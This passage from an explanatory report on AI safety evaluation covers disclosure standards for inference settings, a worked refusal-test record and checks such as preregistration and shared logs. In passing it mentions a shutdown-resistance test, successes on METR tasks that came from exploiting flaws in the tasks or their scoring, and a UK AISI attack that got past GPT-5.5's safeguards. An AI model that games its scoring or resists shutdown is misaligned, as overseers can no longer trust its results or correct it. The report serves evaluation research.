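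Evaluators can also check a provider against a known score before they start. Epoch AI says this is expensive and one of the main reasons evaluating open models takes so long. The developer's own API can serve as the standard, but Epoch notes that it often has weaker data protection, which rules it out for some private tests. A matching accuracy score also doesn't show whether refusal behavior matches. Potraghloo and colleagues recommend testing refusal as well as accuracy before turning on a speed-up, and the same check makes sense before trusting a provider. They compare the number of replies that change from safe to harmful with the number that change from harmful to safe, the same kind of paired count that Kübler and colleagues use for accuracy.

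Self-hosting gives the evaluator the most control. Higton and colleagues got the same label every time on their own hardware. The cost depends on the model. Artificial Analysis ran its reference copy of GLM-5.3 on eight NVIDIA B200 processors and its reference copy of Meta's Muse Spark Open on sixteen GB200s. An evaluator who can't afford that for a whole study may be able to rent the hardware for a few hours and produce a reference sample to test providers against.

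Self-hosting a model does not guarantee that it runs correctly. Ollama's hidden defaults affected models that Pape and colleagues ran on their own machine, and *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the batch size and the number and type of processors can change the replies. With self-hosting, the evaluator can see these settings, record them and change them one at a time, but can answer questions only about the weights. To find out how often a company's customers receive harmful replies, an evaluator has to test that company's endpoint, faults included.

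## What evaluation reports should disclose

Readers can account for the effects of inference settings only if evaluators publish the settings they recorded. Governments, researchers and companies have proposed what evaluators should disclose, but most of the proposals are voluntary, and none fully covers tests of refusal or deception.

### The main proposals and rules

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff who evaluate AI systems. NIST's list of updates still showed no final version in early December.

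According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft says evaluators should document their settings, including the number of trials per test item, check how sensitive results are to the prompt, and qualify their claims. It also encourages them to release transcripts. The Princeton researchers, who ran each task five times in a study of 14 leading models, object that the draft treats repeated trials mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeats to be required because a single run can't show whether an agent always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

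The NAAIMES guide builds on the NIST draft and is also voluntary. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide is the network's first best-practice document and was completed in July. It has the most detailed list of inference settings, and it recommends that evaluators keep full logs and record the exact version of their code.

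The European Union's code of practice has more force. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. NAAIMES notes that an appendix to the code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Nobody can reproduce a result without the prompt, the sampling settings and the limits, so a signatory has to record them, but not necessarily publish them.

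*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes a voluntary checklist for system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Version 1 covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capability. Developers who follow it should report the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under alternative conditions. If a model graded the answers, they should identify it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other graders.

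OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes recommendations that are not binding on anyone, including OpenAI. It says evaluators should state whether they are comparing systems, estimating the most a model can do or testing safeguards, because each purpose needs a different setup. They should also state when a score is only a lower bound. For comparing coding agents, the playbook suggests OpenAI's own open-source program, Codex CLI, as a shared harness. Sharing a harness would hold that setting constant, but it could favour OpenAI's models if the company has tuned them for Codex CLI.

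The GRID card is a research template that Li and colleagues proposed alongside their study of reversing safety rankings. Besides the settings and the score, it requires the range of scores under other configurations and a measure of how often a pass or fail verdict would change. With a pass mark of 70% on the bias test BBQ, their figures imply that Qwen2.5-7B fell on one side of the mark in 28 of 48 configurations and on the other side in 20. The chance that two configurations picked at random disagree is

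2 × 28 × 20 ÷ (48 × 47) = 49.6%,

so a bare "pass" would say almost nothing about the model.

The table compares what four of these documents ask for. For STREAM, it follows the summary checklist.

| Setting | NAAIMES guide | STREAM | OpenAI playbook | GRID card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output limit or budget | Only as one of "all relevant protocol settings" | Part of elicitation | Turns, tokens, time and cost | Not listed |
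| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and top-k, with reasons | Part of elicitation | Not listed | Yes |
| Prompts | Templates | Part of elicitation | Part of the harness | Template and examples, but no system prompt |
| Reasoning effort | Yes | Part of elicitation | Yes | Not listed |
| Provider | Name and known serving details | Not listed | Not listed | Precision and a fingerprint of the weights |
| Safeguards | On or off, with reasons | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
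| Repeats | Trials per item | Number of runs | Attempts and retries | Number of seeds |

The limit on a single response gets little attention, although it has distorted many results. The larger gap is in the kinds of test covered. NAAIMES does not cover refusal, propensity or agent tests. OpenAI covers safeguards but excludes claims about misalignment and propensity, because more work is needed on how the harness affects them. The GRID card applies to alignment benchmarks, but Li and colleagues acknowledge that a version fit for regulators would also need system prompts, moderation, routing, API version and region. The Box Commons asks NIST, in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), to recognise behavioural safety as a separate domain, which would be one way to fill the gap.

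### How much published results disclose

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the minimum information needed to rerun each test. For an ordinary benchmark, this was only the temperature and output limit. For agents, it also included the harness, evaluation plan and task limits.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of these fields. The output limit was missing from 95.6% and the temperature from 93.9%. Every agent result lacked both the plan and the limits. When developers and outsiders had reported the same model on the same benchmark, the developers' entries contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average.

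These figures probably overstate how much is secret. The database draws on evaluation software, leaderboards and volunteers, so it may be missing a temperature reported in a system card's appendix. Some reasoning models also don't accept a temperature setting, so an empty field isn't always an omission. But a reader who must search a separate appendix for every score can't easily compare many models.

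Evidence on individual system cards is older. McCaslin and colleagues cite OpenAI's report on o3, which used a laboratory benchmark that OpenAI had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. The change made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can understand it only if OpenAI documents it well. They also describe developers reporting results only with safeguards on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three system cards from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three predate the standard, so they show developers' earlier habits, not their compliance.

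### A record for one refusal result

Suppose an evaluator sends each of 200 harmful requests to an open model ten times and reports that the model refuses 86% of the time. The record below uses invented values. The last column shows which values the evaluator measured and which the evaluator only requested or accepted without checking.

| Field | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Average refusal rate of one provider's version at ordinary settings | Evaluator's choice |
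| Model version | Model M, September 2026 release, with a fingerprint of the weights | Provider's statement |
| Provider and dates | Provider P, no router, 10–12 November 2026 | Log |
| Precision | 8-bit | Provider's statement |
| System prompt | "You are a helpful assistant." | Log |
| Text or filters added by the provider | None | Provider's statement |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, no fixed seed | Requested |
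| Samples per prompt | 10 | Log |
| Output limit | 16,000 tokens, including reasoning | Requested |
| Truncation | 60 of 1,960 replies (3.1%), reported separately | Measured |
| Reasoning effort | Medium | Requested |
| Reasoning tokens used | 620 per reply on average | Measured |
| Errors | 40 requests failed after three retries, reported separately | Log |
| Harness | Version 2.4.1, with the exact code and prompt template attached | Log |
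| Grader | Named model at temperature 0, instructions attached, agreed with human readers on 188 of 200 replies | Measured |
| Result | 1,634 refusals in 1,900 finished replies (86.0%) | Measured |
| Worst case | 58 of 200 prompts drew at least one reply that was not a refusal | Measured |
| Uncertainty | ±3.9 points for similar prompts, ±1.0 for these prompts | Calculated |

The truncation and error fields let readers calculate how much the missing replies could change the result. Of the 2,000 requests, 100 produced no finished reply. The refusal rate would be 86.7% (1,734 ÷ 2,000) if the model would have refused all of those, and 81.7% (1,634 ÷ 2,000) if it would have refused none. Readers who suspect that most of the cut-off replies were going to be harmful can use the lower figure.

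The record gives two margins of error because ten replies to one prompt tend to be alike. To estimate the refusal rate on new prompts of the same kind, the evaluator needs to know how much the rate varies from prompt to prompt. If its standard deviation across the 200 prompts is 0.28, the 95% margin is

1.96 × 0.28 ÷ √200 = 0.039, or 3.9 points.

If the evaluator only wants to predict what would happen on a rerun of the same 200 prompts, the differences between prompts don't matter. Only the variation among replies to the same prompt does. In this example its variance is about 0.047, so the margin is

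1.96 × √(0.047 ÷ 1,900) = 0.010, or 1 point.

Treating all 1,900 replies as independent would give an uncertainty of 1.6 points, which is too small for new prompts and too large for a rerun of the same prompts. NIST's AI 800-3, a report on the statistics of AI evaluation, recommends a type of statistical model that can separate variation between prompts from variation between reruns. Using data from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks, it finds that this method often measures uncertainty more precisely than current ones.

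### Which earlier errors a record would have exposed

Most of the errors and disputes in earlier sections involved a setting that the evaluator knew or could have measured:

| Case | Most useful field | Did the evaluator know the value? |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 joint arithmetic test | Output limit, answer-extraction rule | Yes |
| Apple's puzzle tests | Truncation rate | Could have measured it |
| Attack success rates before HarmBench | Output limit | Yes |
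| Time horizons at 2.5 million tokens | Task budget | Yes |
| Refusal tests with one reply per prompt | Samples per prompt, temperature | Yes |
| Reversed rankings on XSTest | Prompt template, sampling, scoring method | Yes |
| The pronoun "I" counted as an answer | Scoring rule, with sample replies | Knew the rule, not its effect |
| Shutdown resistance | Full prompt text | Yes |
| Epoch AI's mislabelled GPT-5 runs | Reasoning tokens used | No, but could have measured it |
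| gpt-oss-120b on Azure | Reasoning tokens used | No, but could have measured it |
| Rejected requests marked wrong | Errors and their scoring | Yes |
| R1's illegible reasoning | Provider, with a check against a known score | Had it in the logs |
| Claude Code's changes in 2026 | Product version, date and default effort | Only in part |
| GPT-5's hidden system prompt | None | No |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | None at the time | No |

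Evaluation reports need to record both the requested reasoning effort and the number of reasoning tokens used. The mislabelled GPT-5 runs were labelled "high", so a field for requested effort would have repeated the mistake. Only the token count could have revealed it.

The provider field would have been less decisive for R1. Readers would have seen that every reply came from Targon, and anyone who doubted the result would have known to try another provider. But a provider's name doesn't show whether its service is faulty, so the evaluator would also have needed a benchmark score to compare with DeepSeek's.

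Evaluators could not have disclosed GPT-5's hidden system prompt, because they can't list text that nobody has revealed. When Claude requests were misrouted, a report could have listed every setting correctly and still contained distorted results. The evaluation date would have helped readers identify results that might be affected only after Anthropic published when the fault had occurred.

### What providers would have to supply

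Evaluators can't disclose settings that the provider keeps from them, so providers share the duty to disclose. They would need to supply at least version identifiers, a change log and confirmation of the settings they applied.

One model name can cover several deployments, so a useful identifier would change whenever the provider changed the weights, precision, chat template, serving software or any instructions it added. Azure's gpt-oss-120b would then have had different identifiers before and after Microsoft's software update, and nobody would have pooled the two sets of results by accident.

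The change log would give the date of each change, including changes to default values. It should also list faults the provider discovers later, with their dates and the share of requests affected. Evaluators could then check old results against the log. Anthropic's reports on its 2025 server faults and the 2026 decline in Claude Code contain much of this, but the company published them only after users had complained for weeks.

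Confirmation means each reply includes the settings the server used, not just the ones the evaluator requested. If a server ignored the requested temperature or changed "medium" effort to "high", the reply would show it. For routed requests, the reply would also include the name of the company that ran the model. The harness could compare the requested and applied values and stop the run at the first mismatch.

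A provider that wants to keep its added instructions private could return a hash of them, a short code calculated from the text. The code changes if the text does but doesn't reveal the wording. An evaluator would at least learn that hidden text existed and whether it had changed between two runs. The provider would have to hash the text without the parts that change routinely, such as the current date in GPT-5's hidden prompt, or the code would be different every day.

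None of the commitments listed in OpenAI's playbook covers version identifiers, change logs or confirmation of settings. The company does say it gives evaluators advice on elicitation and, where they need it, access to reasoning traces, which METR and Apollo Research have used since GPT-5.

Even full confirmation would not reveal a fault that the provider hasn't noticed. NAAIMES therefore recommends running a small set of questions first and investigating any large difference from the developer's results.

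### Cost, secrecy and trust

Most of the record takes little effort to produce, because the harness already holds the settings and can export them. Reuel and colleagues note that forms filled in by hand have a poor track record, so they designed their system to extract the information from existing sources. Running ten samples per prompt, however, costs about ten times as much as running one, and NAAIMES does not specify which practices an evaluator with a small budget should prioritise. A reasonable minimum is to publish the full configuration every time and pay for many repeats only when the claim concerns rare behaviour or individual prompts.

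Preparing everything for release takes more work than exporting settings. Li and colleagues promised to publish their code, fingerprints of the model files and every reply, but did not include them with their submission. They wrote that a paper on this subject "should not pretend to have solved reproducibility".

Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, since a system prompt can reveal how a product works and serving methods affect running costs. These reasons don't apply to the temperature, output limit or number of samples that an evaluator chose for a test. Governments can be just as secretive. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that on 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but it did not release the document, the metrics or the start date.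 If a company announced that its model had passed such a test, outsiders could not tell what the result meant.

Security is a better reason to withhold some details. According to OpenAI, UK AISI's experts found an attack on GPT-5.5 that got past its safeguards for every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. They used Codex to build a harness that reapplied the attack on each turn. Publishing that harness in full would give attackers a working tool. McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers leave such details out of the public report but show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from it. Developers can still disclose settings such as token budgets and truncation rates, which give an attacker very little help.

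A complete record can also be false or misleading. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars. An AI developer could mislead without lying by trying many configurations, picking a flattering one and describing it accurately. The GRID card's range of scores is meant to expose this, but Li and colleagues admit that a company could also choose a flattering set of alternatives. They suggest that someone other than the company making the claim should control the card.

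Outside checks are still rare. Reuel and colleagues found that 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in their database had scores from only one party. Several organisations had reported the same metric in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. The threshold doesn't account for random variation, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Disclosure gives other people something specific to test, though it doesn't prove that a score is right.

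### Sweeps, preregistration, logs and replication

To show how much a setting matters, a report has to give scores for several values of it, not only the value used. This works well for token budgets, where a curve can replace a single score. Varying many settings is harder. Li and colleagues found that no single setting dominated on any benchmark, and that interactions between settings accounted for 41% to 54% of the variation in scores. Changing one setting at a time therefore understates how far the score can move. Testing every combination in their study took 1,764 runs for three small models, which few evaluators could afford with a leading model. Evaluators could instead vary the two or three settings most likely to affect the claim, such as the system prompt and reasoning effort in a test of deception.

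Preregistration limits evaluators' freedom to choose a configuration after seeing the results. NAAIMES calls it best practice, but Reuel and colleagues found no link to a preregistration for any of the 635 benchmarks they covered. Preregistration doesn't prevent mistakes, but a public plan can make them visible, as it did when Gringras's study of scaffolds used an output limit half the planned value. When evaluators need to tune the settings first, NAAIMES advises them to do so on roughly 70% to 80% of the test items and report the score on the rest. If they tune and score on the same items, the settings may suit those particular questions and the score may overstate what the model can do on others.

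Readers can find problems in shared logs that nobody thought to include in a form. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours. According to OpenAI's playbook, the estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or scoring. A list of settings would not have revealed this. The Princeton researchers likewise found from transcripts of customer-service agents that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final scores did not show. Logs that the evaluator has already saved take little effort to share, so sharing them probably brings the most benefit for the effort of any of these measures, except where the logs contain dangerous material or private test questions.

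Replication is the strongest check, but only if it changes the setting that may have distorted the result. When METR expanded its tasks and moved to new software, it retested models under the new setup so that readers would not mistake the effect of the switch for a change in the models. The R1 error came to light partly by luck, because the original provider, Targon, no longer offered the model. A replication that matched every recorded setting, including the provider, would probably have produced the same gibberish and seemed to confirm the finding.
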